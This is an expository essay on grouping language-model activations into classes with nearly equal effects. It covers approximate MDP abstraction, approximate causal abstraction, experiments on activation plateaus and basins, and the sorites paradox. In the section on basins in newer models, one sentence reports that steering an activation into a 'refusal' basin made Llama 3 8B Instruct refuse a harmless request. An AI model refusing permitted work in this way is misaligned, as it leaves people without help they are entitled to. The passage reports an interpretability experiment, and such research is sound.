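Even-Dar and Mansour show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem comes from comparing the probability of reaching each class separately. If two states each spread their probability evenly over n successors but share none of them, their probabilities of reaching any one successor differ by at most 1/n. In an example of this kind, merging states makes two policies look equally good even though one earns at most 6 in total and the other earns close to the maximum possible, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

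Adding up the absolute differences over all classes fixes this. If the sum is at most ε, and the rewards also differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2εVₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value. For γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, this bound is again 200ε, however many states there are.

The same choice arises with next-token distributions. Two activations might each lead the model to spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, with no token in common. The largest difference for any one token is 0.001, but the total variation distance is 1. An interpreter who sets a tolerance for each token could merge the two activations, while one who uses total variation would keep them apart.

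### Finding the smallest partition

If many partitions satisfy the tolerance, we might choose the one with the fewest classes. For exact equivalence, a fast method starts with states grouped by reward and keeps splitting any class whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other class. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that when the tolerance is above zero, it is NP-complete to decide whether a valid partition with at most K classes exists.

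The proof shows that the difficulty comes from clustering. It starts with a set of points to be divided into at most K groups, each with a diameter of at most ε. Each point becomes a state, and each of its coordinates becomes the reward for one action. Every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random, so states differ only in their rewards. A fast method for merging states would therefore solve the clustering problem quickly too.

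This is the "diameter at most ε" rule from the previous section. It was easy to apply in the running example because all the effects lay on one line, so we could start at the lowest probability and make each class as wide as the tolerance allows. With a large vocabulary, the effects have many dimensions, and we can't build the classes this way.

Even-Dar and Mansour also give a fast approximate algorithm. It draws a line between every two states with similar rewards, then removes the line between any two states that no valid partition could put in the same class. Each connected piece of the resulting graph consists of states joined by chains of lines. If every piece has a diameter, counted in lines, below √N, the algorithm makes each piece a class. Otherwise, it returns a model at least as fine as the original states.

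If the procedure merges the pieces, it produces no more classes than the smallest valid partition, but the tolerance can grow to √N × ε. This is because, by the triangle inequality, the effects of two states in a piece whose diameter is D lines can differ by up to Dε. If the procedure does not merge the pieces, it produces at most about 2√N times as many classes as necessary. This follows because the members of a valid class must all be joined to each other by lines, and no three states on a shortest path are all joined this way. Each class can therefore contain at most two states from the path, so a path of √N states requires at least about √N/2 classes.

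For 10,000 states, this means a tolerance up to 100 times larger or up to 200 times as many classes. With ε = 0.05, the larger tolerance would be 5, which exceeds the maximum possible sum of differences between two distributions, 2. The guarantee is therefore useful only when ε is very small or the chains are short.

### Fixed buckets

Requiring a transitive rule from the start avoids this difficulty. Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, summarises work with co-authors from 2018 on families of state abstractions that are efficient to compute and preserve near-optimal behaviour with high probability across many related tasks. One construction rounds action values into fixed buckets. If each bucket has width w, a state s is described by the numbers

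b(s, a) = ⌊Q(s, a)/w⌋, one for each action a,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. States with the same list of numbers form a class.

This relation is transitive because it compares lists for equality, like the bins in causal feature learning. Two values in the same bucket differ by less than w, so the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² applies with ε = w. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. The computation is also simple because each state's list depends only on that state, so the states can be processed in any order.

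As with any bins, an edge can separate nearly identical values, and shifting the edges changes the classes, but the loss bound holds wherever the edges are.

Bucket edges can also create unnecessary classes. A group of values no wider than w can fall into at most two buckets, so with one action the construction produces at most twice as many classes as necessary. With m actions, the factor can be as large as 2ᵐ. This is 8 for three actions, but if we treated the probability of each token in a vocabulary of 151,936 as an action, the factor would be too large to be a useful guarantee.

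A small error can move an action value into another bucket if the value is near an edge. Suppose the action values are spread evenly and we know each one to within 0.001. With buckets of width w = 0.01, about 20% of the values are close enough to an edge for this to happen. If each state has three independent action values, the class is uncertain for 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of states. An agent can tolerate this uncertainty because it loses little by using either class, but it is a more serious problem for an interpreter who reports that an activation has value 17 of some macro-variable.

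Abel's results mostly concern discrete and often finite state spaces, and he leaves continuous spaces to future work. Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020), in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, later trained a map from a continuous state space to a discrete one and proved that the loss of value is bounded. This bound can hold for a grouping with sharp edges even if the continuous space has no natural boundaries.

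### Approximate causal abstraction

An interpreter usually wants to predict the effects of interventions rather than collect rewards. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) define how accurate a high-level causal model must be for this purpose. Their main example is the El Niño study, and they note that its high-level model only approximated the actual outcomes.

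Their definition compares two ways of reaching a high-level prediction. We can intervene on the low-level system, let it run, and translate the result into high-level terms. Or we can translate the intervention first and let the high-level model predict the result. In an exact abstraction, both routes always agree. In an approximate one, we measure the distance between the two results and take the largest distance over all allowed interventions and contexts. If this worst case is at most α, the high-level model is an *α-approximate abstraction* of the system. (When the two models have different contexts, the definition uses the most favourable way of matching them.)

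For activations and a fixed prompt, let C(h) be the class of activation h, and let G(c) be the distribution that the high-level model predicts for class c. The condition is then

d(F(h), G(C(h))) ≤ α for every allowed h.

In the running example, the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.50 to 0.66 in steps of 0.04. If G predicts the midpoint of each class, the smallest possible α is half the diameter of the widest class:

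| Classes | Predicted probability of "Paris" | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|
| Each activation alone | Exact | 0 |
| {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄, a₅} | 0.52, 0.58, 0.64 | 0.02 |
| {a₁}, {a₂, a₃}, {a₄, a₅} | 0.50, 0.56, 0.64 | 0.02 |
| {a₁, a₂, a₃}, {a₄, a₅} | 0.54, 0.64 | 0.04 |
| All five together | 0.58 | 0.08 |

We can check α against the network, unlike a cluster label. We can also use it to compare groupings from different algorithms on a common scale. But α gives no reason to prefer the grouping in the second row over the one in the third, since both have the same number of classes and the same α.

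The result depends on which interventions we allow. α may be small if we allow only activations that real prompts produce, but if we allow any vector, we must include the worst one in each class. Beckers and colleagues recognise that using the worst case can be too strict, since high-level models often exclude rare cases on purpose. When we set a room to 70°F, we do not consider heating one corner to an extreme temperature and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. They therefore also allow a distribution over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, and measure the average error.

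A grouping can pass a test of average error but fail a test of worst-case error at the same threshold. Suppose we put all five activations in one class, predict 0.58 for each, and choose each equally often. The errors are 0.08, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.08. Their average, 0.048, is within a threshold of 0.05, but the largest error, 0.08, is not. Similarly, the average error over ordinary text could be small even if a rare activation has a very different effect.

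### How errors add across several abstractions

Interpreters may simplify a network in stages, for instance by grouping activations and then grouping outcomes. Beckers and colleagues show that the total error depends on the order of the exact and approximate steps. If we abstract exactly and then replace the high-level model with one within α of it, the total error is at most α. If we first replace the low-level system with one within α of it and then abstract exactly, the error can grow to kα. Here k is the largest factor by which translating into high-level terms stretches the distance between two results.

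This factor can be very large when the high-level outcome is discrete. If the high-level model records only the most probable token, the two earlier distributions, which give "Paris" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, have different outcomes even though they are only 0.02 apart in total variation. If different outcomes count as a distance of 1, k is at least 50, and pairs that are closer together on opposite sides of the tie require an arbitrarily large k.

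The triangle inequality extends this to two approximate abstractions in a row. Let the first have error α₁ and the second α₂, and let k be the stretching factor of the second translation. Translating the first error into the new terms makes it at most kα₁, and the second abstraction then adds at most α₂. The total is therefore at most

kα₁ + α₂.

Grouping tokens never increases total variation, so if the second translation only groups tokens, k is at most 1 and the total error is at most the sum of the two errors. The running example reaches this bound. Grouping the activations as {a₁, a₂}, {a₃} and {a₄, a₅} gives an error of 0.02 and predictions of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.64. Merging these three classes into one with a prediction of 0.58 adds at most 0.06. The total of 0.08 is the actual error for a₁ and a₅.

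An approximate grouping is also an exact description of a slightly different system. If we replace F(h) with the prediction G(C(h)) for every activation, the classes become exact and no effect changes by more than α. Over many steps, however, a small change to the system may not be enough to make the grouping exact. Spork and colleagues prove that for every ε up to ¼, however small, there are two Markov chains that are ε-bisimilar but cannot be made exactly bisimilar by changing each state's transition probabilities by a total of ¼ or less.

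### Letting an agent's utilities decide

All these guarantees depend on a measure of distance, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of measure open. Two researchers who study the same data may care about different variables, so a model that one finds accurate may be a poor approximation for the other.

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) propose that an agent's utilities should determine which differences between effects count in the grouping. Exact equality would treat the probabilities .026 and .024 in their smoking example as different effects, but whether that difference matters depends on the decision the agent has to make.

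Suppose a patient's probability of getting a disease is 0.024 in one state and 0.026 in another. The disease would cost the patient 100,000 units, and a treatment is certain to prevent it. The treatment is worth buying if its price is less than the probability times 100,000. At a price of 1,000, the patient should buy it in both states, so we can merge them. At a price of 2,500, the break-even probability is 0.025. The patient should then buy the treatment at 0.026 but not at 0.024, so the states belong in different classes.

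The rule is transitive if two states are equivalent exactly when they have the same set of best actions, because it then rests on an equality, like Wang and colleagues' relation for robot models. If states only had to share at least one best action, ties could break transitivity. For example, at a probability of exactly 0.025 and a price of 2,500, taking and refusing the treatment are equally good. Under that weaker rule, 0.024 would be equivalent to 0.025, and 0.025 to 0.026, but 0.024 would not be equivalent to 0.026.

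This rule has sharp edges like any other, but a wrong choice near them does less harm. A patient with a probability of 0.024 who takes the treatment pays 2,500 to avoid an expected cost of 2,400, a loss of only 100. Edges between fixed buckets lack this justification, because their positions depend on the buckets' width and starting point rather than on any decision the agent faces.

One objection is that the variables then depend on the user's interests. At a price of 2,500, the rule merges probabilities of 0.03 and 0.99, since the patient should take the treatment in both cases. A doctor deciding whether to keep the patient in hospital would want to separate them. Similarly, two interpreters of the same network could arrive at different macro-variables without either being wrong.

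The classes depend on which actions and utilities we choose, but they are not subjective in every sense. Once we specify the actions and utilities, the network determines the partition, and anyone can check it. A tolerance of 0.05 also reflects someone's interests, but the people who set it usually don't say whose. Dependence on actions and utilities is harmless for an operator who has one decision to make, such as whether to block an answer, and needs only the distinctions that affect it.

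The problem is more serious for someone who wants a general explanation of how a network works, because such an explanation should serve many decisions. Each additional decision can split classes but never merge them, and for any two different probabilities, some price puts the break-even point between them. If the classes must serve every possible decision, only activations with exactly the same effect stay together, and in a continuous space those classes are almost always too small to be useful.

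## What perturbation experiments on language models show

In the full activation space, an ε-chain connects any two activations at every tolerance above zero. But real prompts produce a much smaller set of activations. If the effects of those activations fell into well-separated groups, the gap condition would hold for some tolerance, and ε-similarity would divide the activations into classes without a clustering algorithm.

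The available experiments measure how much perturbing an activation changes a language model's output. They found large regions, called *plateaus*, in which the output changes very little. These plateaus are the best evidence so far that a network might have natural classes of activations with nearly equal effects, though the experiments do not test this directly.

### How an interpolation experiment works

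In most of these experiments, the experimenter moves an activation gradually from one value to another. Janiak and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Choose two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top predictions for these are "quiet" and "a".
2. Run the model on both and save the activations at the last token after the first layer. Call them A and B.
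3. Compute 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, A + α(B − A), where α runs from 0 to 1.
4. For each point, run the first prompt again with the point written in at the last token.
5. Measure the straight-line distance d(α) between the resulting last-layer activation and the one from the unpatched run, and divide it by d(1), the distance at B.

If the last-layer activation moved steadily in one direction, d(α)/d(1) would equal α and the curve would have a slope of 1 everywhere. With two plateaus and a boundary between them, the curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. Where the slope is 10, moving 2% of the way from A to B produces 20% of the total change.

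The outcome in step 5 is a vector, so d is not the total variation distance between next-token distributions. The earlier results about chains still apply because d obeys the triangle inequality. But two last-layer activations that differ mainly in length can be far apart under d, even though the final normalisation makes their effects almost the same. As a partial check, the team tracked the score difference between the top two predictions in three examples, and those curves had a similar shape.

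A curve of this kind cannot contain a true gap, because the distance takes every value between 0 and d(1) along the line. A steep section shows only that the intermediate effects occupy a short stretch of the line, and real activations may rarely fall in that stretch.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for plateaus because superposition suggests they should exist. According to this theory, a network represents more features of its input than its activations have dimensions, using one direction per feature. The directions overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that computes with such features should need a way to suppress this noise, so small perturbations to its activations should have little effect.

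One experiment used GPT-2 small and 10-token passages of web text. It rotated an early activation at the last token towards a random direction, kept the activation's length fixed, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and perturbed next-token distributions. When the starting activation came from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

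The comparison with random vectors is essential because this divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability, so its curve starts flat even if the probabilities change at a constant rate. This initial flatness would appear whether the perturbation started from a real activation or a random vector, but only the real activations showed the long flat stretch.

To compare how soon different directions leave a plateau, Heimersheim and Mendel used a fixed divergence of 0.5 as the threshold. This is generous. With a two-token vocabulary, if a perturbation lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.73 to 0.27, the divergence is only 0.46. The original and perturbed activations would count as being on the same plateau, although the model's most likely answer has changed. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a perturbation towards another real activation crossed the threshold sooner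 than one in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones in the same model. They built the artificial activations from the components found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a small number of active components. For each of 1,000 perturbations, they recorded the point at which the last-layer activation had moved by 20 units. The artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, even when they imitated how the components of real activations relate to each other.

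The experiments measured distances between activations because plots of the Kullback–Leibler divergence tended to obscure the plateaus. Effect equivalence concerns the next-token distribution, where plateaus that are distinct in the last layer may be less distinct.

### Sharp jumps between dissimilar prompts

Janiak and colleagues applied their interpolation method to five Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2-0.5B, three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave curves with two flat ends and a sharp jump between them, while three pairs of similar prompts gave nearly straight lines. One similar pair was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text with "dust" in place of "mist".

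They then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models. In OLMo it became steeper during training, though the smaller OLMo model levelled off earlier. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

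A steeper median can mean that boundaries have become sharper or that more pairs have a boundary between them. To investigate, the team took planes through three activations of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how closely the model's output there matched its output at each of the three activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, solid regions appeared and their edges sharpened, and in some planes a region seemed to split in two.

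The team concluded that similar prompts probably share a plateau. A straight line does not establish this, because dividing by d(1) removes the size of the effect. Two activations that give "Paris" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.501 could produce the same line as two that give it 0.50 and 0.66. The line shows only that there is no sharp boundary between the two activations. The effect changes evenly from one to the other, with no stretch where real activations would be unlikely to provide the links of an ε-chain.

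Differences in the last token may explain some of the separation more simply. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs with a maximum slope above 10 had different last tokens. After one layer, an activation probably still reflects mainly the token at its own position, so the sharp boundaries may arise partly because the vocabulary is discrete. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump near the middle.

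In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar prompt pairs differed less from each other. The team suggests that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, two prompts with only gradual variation between them in a small model may have a boundary between them in a larger one.

Together, the results suggest that coarse classes can be well separated while effects within each class vary gradually. For example, suppose one class contains the five activations of the running example, which give "Paris" probabilities from 0.50 to 0.66, and another contains three activations that give it 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The probabilities differ by at most 0.16 within a class and by at least 0.44 between classes.

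| Tolerance ε | Transitive? | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Yes | Eight, with one member each |
| 0.02 to just below 0.16 | No | Depend on the algorithm |
| 0.16 to just below 0.44 | Yes | The two coarse classes |
| 0.44 to just below 0.64 | No | Depend on the algorithm |
| 0.64 and above | Yes | One |

Any tolerance in the third row gives the same coarse classes. The gap condition, which is stricter than transitivity, holds from 0.16 to just below 0.22. Dividing the first class further requires a smaller tolerance, at which ε-similarity again fails to be transitive.

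### Plateaus sharpen from layer to layer

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, plateaus form gradually. Each layer after the patch flattens the ends of the curve a little more and steepens the middle. Patching later in the model, while still measuring at the last layer, gives a smoother curve because fewer layers remain to sharpen it. Early layers sharpen the curve somewhat more than late ones.

A simple function shows how many small contributions can produce a sharp boundary. Let a number x between 0 and 1 stand for an activation's position on the line from A to B, and suppose that each layer replaces x with

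g(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

This function leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other activation towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. An activation of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.03 after five. By symmetry, 0.6 becomes 0.97 after five layers. Activations of 0 and 0.4 therefore end up 0.03 apart, while activations of 0.4 and 0.6, which started closer together, end up 0.94 apart. At a tolerance of 0.05, the activations that started at 0 and 0.4 first count as similar after five layers, since they are still 0.10 apart after four.

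The output still runs continuously from 0 to 1 however many layers we add, so a chain from one end to the other takes twenty steps at ε = 0.05. The extra layers squeeze the middle of the chain into a smaller part of the original line. After five layers the slope at the centre is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a step there covers less than 0.007 of the line. Sharpening therefore makes real activations less likely to include every point the chain needs, but the relation on the whole line is still not transitive.

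The plateaus in GPT-2 Large come mainly from the feed-forward blocks. To test a type of block, we can freeze its output by replacing it at every interpolation step with its average over all the steps, so that it can't respond to the change. Freezing the attention blocks has little effect on the curves, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removes the plateaus entirely. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also attribute the error correction they observed in newer models mainly to feed-forward layers.

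Plateaus also appear in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations before they enter a block. The developers of this version made it by fine-tuning the ordinary model, so LayerNorm may still contribute to plateaus in models that have it.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after an experimenter adds a vector to an activation, the perturbed and unperturbed activations point in increasingly similar directions over the following layers. It also reports that the component along the added vector decays exponentially.

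The apparent classes therefore depend on where the experimenter patches and where they measure. Experimenters who measure the effect on the next-token distribution still have to choose which layer to patch. A tolerance that gives clear classes after layer 1 may not do so after layer 30, where few layers remain to reduce the differences. Experimenters who make a claim about a macro-variable therefore have to specify the layer as well as the prompts.

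### Basins in newer models

Finlayson and colleagues studied the same phenomenon in Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers moved as the angle changed. Where the speed is low, the layers draw neighbouring activations together relative to the surrounding regions. Finlayson and colleagues call such a region a basin, and a peak in speed between two basins a "velocity barrier".

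Pairs of activations from real text had a barrier between them, while pairs of synthetic activations drawn to match the statistics of real ones generally shared a basin. In a test with 128 new pairs of real activations, barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference appeared only when the activations passed through several layers. With a single layer, the speed curves for real and synthetic activations did not differ significantly.

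These barriers are stronger evidence of separation than the GPT-2 results, but they do not yet provide a partition that is useful for interpretation. If a barrier separates nearly every pair of real activations, there may be almost as many basins as activations.

The team found coarser basins along directions with a known meaning. In Llama, they examined planes defined by the directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. Each language's activations fell into a separate basin, and the English basin was the largest. When they moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's most probable next token changed from English to Chinese.

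They used these basins to choose how far to move each activation. On a type of text not used for tuning, adding the same tuned vector to every activation left 8.2% of predicted tokens non-Chinese. Moving each activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin reduced this to 6.6% and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single activation at the start of the response into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse a harmless request. The basins therefore predict the effects of interventions, at least for distinctions as broad as language and refusal.

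The results are probably more complex for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. A fine-grained macro-variable would need boundaries between such activations.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) presents evidence that such broad classes are connected. Interpolating between two internal states that produced the same behaviour preserved the behaviour along the whole path. In tests with French, German and Spanish, this held even when the states came from different training data. The result suggests that each behaviour has one connected region rather than several separate ones. It does not show that a gap surrounds the region, because a connected region can still change gradually into neighbouring ones.

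### A jump can depend on the path

An interpolation curve describes only one route between two activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and moved between the averages in 50 steps.

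Probability jumped between days that are not adjacent in the week along a straight line, but moved steadily from each day to the next along a curve fitted through the average activations for all seven days. A gradual route can therefore exist between Monday and Thursday even if there is a sharp jump on the straight line between them, and an ε-chain can follow that route.

The team constructed the intermediate points on the curve, so the results do not show how many real prompts produce activations there. The averages of real activations could still form seven separate classes. But Janiak and colleagues' experiments along straight lines cannot rule out gradual routes through activations that the researchers did not examine.

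Distances between activations may also combine gradual change with a jump. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between activations for different numbers in six models. A formula based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms ranked these distances fairly well. Adding a constant for pairs on opposite sides of 10 improved the fit at every layer in the main analysis. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the best rank correlation only from 0.921 to 0.940, but at the boundary of 100 the correlation rose from 0.442 to 0.676.

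Cacioli found no such jump between hot and cold temperatures, where the wording of the number does not change. The jumps he did find coincide with a change in the number of digits, so the form of the input may cause them. They are also jumps in the positions of activations, so we cannot infer from them how much the activations' effects differ.

### Why a single tolerance is hard to choose

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied the shape of plateaus and faced the problem of choosing a threshold. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and recorded the *plateau-breaking angle*, the smallest angle at which the change near the end of the network exceeded a threshold. For each direction, they took the median response over 30 five-token prompts.

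They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. If the network responds only to the overall size of a perturbation, a mixture should break the plateau as easily as either direction alone, once we allow for how sensitive each direction is. If the network is especially sensitive to the two pure directions, a mixture has to go further. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, and let α be the angle for a mixture. The mixing angle φ runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). They fitted the equation

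(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

An exponent of p = 2 means that the pure directions have no special status, and a higher p means that they do. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁.

The factor in front of sin α₁ is 1 for p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit.

Contrastive directions come from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their median exponent was 2.30, compared with about 2 for random directions and other controls. Contrastive directions had exponents above 2 in all six models tested, which had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction, so the plateaus are only slightly aligned with meaningful directions.

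Their main model, Gemma-2-9B, had clear plateaus. Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception, so this exception may depend on the model version or the method.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, based on typical responses to random directions, but abandoned it because sensitivity varied too much. When they measured the effect by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The least sensitive directions never reached the common threshold, while the most sensitive crossed it at very small angles. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

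For small effects, a 70-fold difference in divergence corresponds to about an 8-fold difference in the change in probability (the square root of 70), which is still a wide range for a single tolerance to cover. Suppose the probability of "Paris" changes by at most 0.40 along one direction and 0.05 along another. At ε = 0.05, a modest rotation along the first direction leaves the plateau, but no rotation along the second does. At ε = 0.01, both directions have a boundary, but an interpreter would also separate many activations along the first direction whose effects differ only slightly.

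A single ε is still consistent despite this variation. A direction along which the effect never changes by more than 0.05 may not matter to someone who has chosen that tolerance. But the variation shows that the network itself provides no obvious scale for choosing ε. Separate thresholds don't solve the problem, because "nearly the same" then means a different amount of change for each pair, and an interpreter can't combine the results into one partition.

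Halving or doubling the thresholds left the exponents above 2. This is good evidence that the shape of a plateau's boundary does not depend on one particular threshold. The activations inside the boundary could still change with the threshold, just as circles of different radii have the same shape but contain different sets of points.

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppress the contribution of attention in Pythia-410M from a chosen layer onwards and call the output "effectively invariant" if it changes by at most ε. They describe this tolerance as a measurement choice and say that the resulting regions depend on both the tolerance and the measure of distance.

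All these definitions compare a changed output with one reference output, so a plateau is the set of all activations ε-similar to one activation. The plateaus of two different activations can overlap without being equal, like the sets [a₂] and [a₃] in the running example.

### The missing histogram

None of these experiments shows whether the activations of ordinary prompts satisfy the gap condition. Janiak and colleagues divided each distance by the total for its pair, which makes the shapes of curves comparable but hides how large the effects are. They also did not estimate the number of regions, and their planes show only two of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started their perturbations from only 30 prompts.

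It is also unclear why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour the explanation that error correction protects individual features, but they acknowledge others. Training may produce a general robustness unrelated to features. Or real activations may lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back to it. In that case, a plateau would show that the network is insensitive to displacements away from the surface, but effects could still vary gradually along it.

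A histogram of effect distances would be a more direct test. An experimenter would choose a layer and a fixed prompt, collect the activations that 1,000 other prompts produce at that layer, and patch each one into a run on the fixed prompt. Just 1,000 patched runs would give 499,500 pairwise total variation distances between next-token distributions. If the histogram had many small distances, many large ones and none between some ε and 2ε, the gap condition would hold for that sample.

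Even one activation in the band between two classes can make the relation intransitive. In the example with two coarse classes, the relation was transitive for tolerances from 0.16 to just below 0.44. Suppose another prompt produces an activation that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.28. The upper limit then drops to just below 0.22, and within this smaller range the new activation forms a third class. At a tolerance of 0.25, it is similar to two of the three members of the lower class and to one member of the upper class, so it links the two classes. In a large sample, a few activations like this would be barely visible in the histogram. The experimenter should therefore also apply D'Andrea and colleagues' test, which checks whether every pair of activations in each connected group is similar, and repeat it with more prompts and at other layers.

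*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) has the closest published plots, but they show distances between the representations of different contexts rather than between effects. In all five families of models it covers, there is a gap between zero and the smallest distance. If effect distances had the same pattern, a tolerance inside that gap would put every activation in a class of its own. Useful classes require a gap at larger distances, with many small distances below it.

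## What the sorites problem adds

Any partition that splits a chain of nearly equivalent activations has to put two neighbours in different classes. People who use words such as "tall" or "heap" seem to face the same problem, and philosophers have argued about it since ancient Greece. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) credits the puzzle to Eubulides (fourth century BC). The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, Greek for heap.

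### From heaps to effect classes

Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, states the argument like this (Delia Graff later published as Delia Graff Fara):

1. 10,000 grains of sand can form a heap.
2. For any number n, if n + 1 grains can form a heap, then so can n grains.
3. Therefore, one grain can form a heap.

Using premise 2 a total of 9,999 times leads from the first line to the last. The same argument works for a class A of activations:

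1. a₁ is in A.
2. If an activation is in A, then so is every activation ε-similar to it.
3. Therefore, a₅ is in A.

In the running example, a₁ to a₅ give "Paris" probabilities from 0.50 to 0.66 in steps of 0.04, so getting from a₁ to a₅ takes four uses of premise 2 at ε = 0.05. In the full activation space, an ε-chain joins any two activations, so by the same argument, all of them would be in A.

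Following Crispin Wright, philosophers call premise 2 a principle of tolerance. We can call it the *step premise* to avoid confusion with the tolerance ε.

The heap argument also works in reverse. One grain is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so there are no heaps. Similarly, if a₅ is in a class B, the step premise puts a₁ in B. Since a partition puts each activation in exactly one class, A and B must be the same. The step premise therefore leads to the same single class that single linkage returns.

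Every partition that splits an ε-chain makes the step premise false. Suppose the chain is c₀, c₁, …, cₙ, with c₀ in a cell A of the partition and cₙ outside it. Let cₖ be the first member outside A. Then cₖ₋₁ is in A and is ε-similar to cₖ, so the boundary of A separates two ε-similar activations, and the step premise fails for that pair.

In the full activation space, this happens at every tolerance above zero, so any partition with more than one class puts pairs of activations with arbitrarily close effects into different classes.

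### What is undecided about an effect class

Graff points out that rejecting the step premise does not solve the puzzle about heaps, because we also want to know why nobody can say which instance is false and why the premise seemed so plausible. For effect classes, the false instances are easy to find. In the partition {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄, a₅}, the premise fails for a₂ with a₃ and for a₃ with a₄, and a program could list every such pair in a large sample.

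Unlike "heap", ε-similarity is not vague. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes vagueness in its broadest sense as uncertainty in a representation. Once we fix the prompts, the distance and ε, there is no uncertainty about whether two activations are ε-similar.

A relation can be precise and still fail to be transitive. *Wang's paradox* (Dummett 1975) gives the example of a clock whose minute hand jumps 6 minutes of arc every second, when the smallest rotation anyone can see is 24 minutes of arc. The hand looks unmoved after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, but not after 4. The cutoff is exactly 3 seconds, even though no one can see the hand move between the third second and the fourth. In the same way, the activations ε-similar to a₁ are exactly a₁ and a₂.

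It is undecided where to draw the boundaries of the classes and whether any place is better than the others. Theories of vagueness are mostly about what words mean, but each also includes a position on both questions.

### Hidden boundaries

*Epistemicists*, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Some number of grains is the smallest that can form a heap, so the step premise is false. According to Williamson, speakers' dispositions to use the word fix the boundary, but no one knows all of these dispositions or how they determine it. He adds that knowledge needs a margin for error. We can know that a shade is blue only if very slightly different shades are blue too, so we cannot know that a blue shade right beside the boundary is blue.

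The obvious objection is that the function seems unknowable as well as unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we could recognise the right function only by checking that it gave the right boundaries, which we cannot know.

This objection is even more serious for effect classes, because there are no speakers whose habits could fix a boundary. There is only a function F that an interpreter can compute, and nothing about F makes the step from a₂ to a₃ more important than the step from a₃ to a₄. A hidden boundary would have to be a fact beyond all the effects the activations have.

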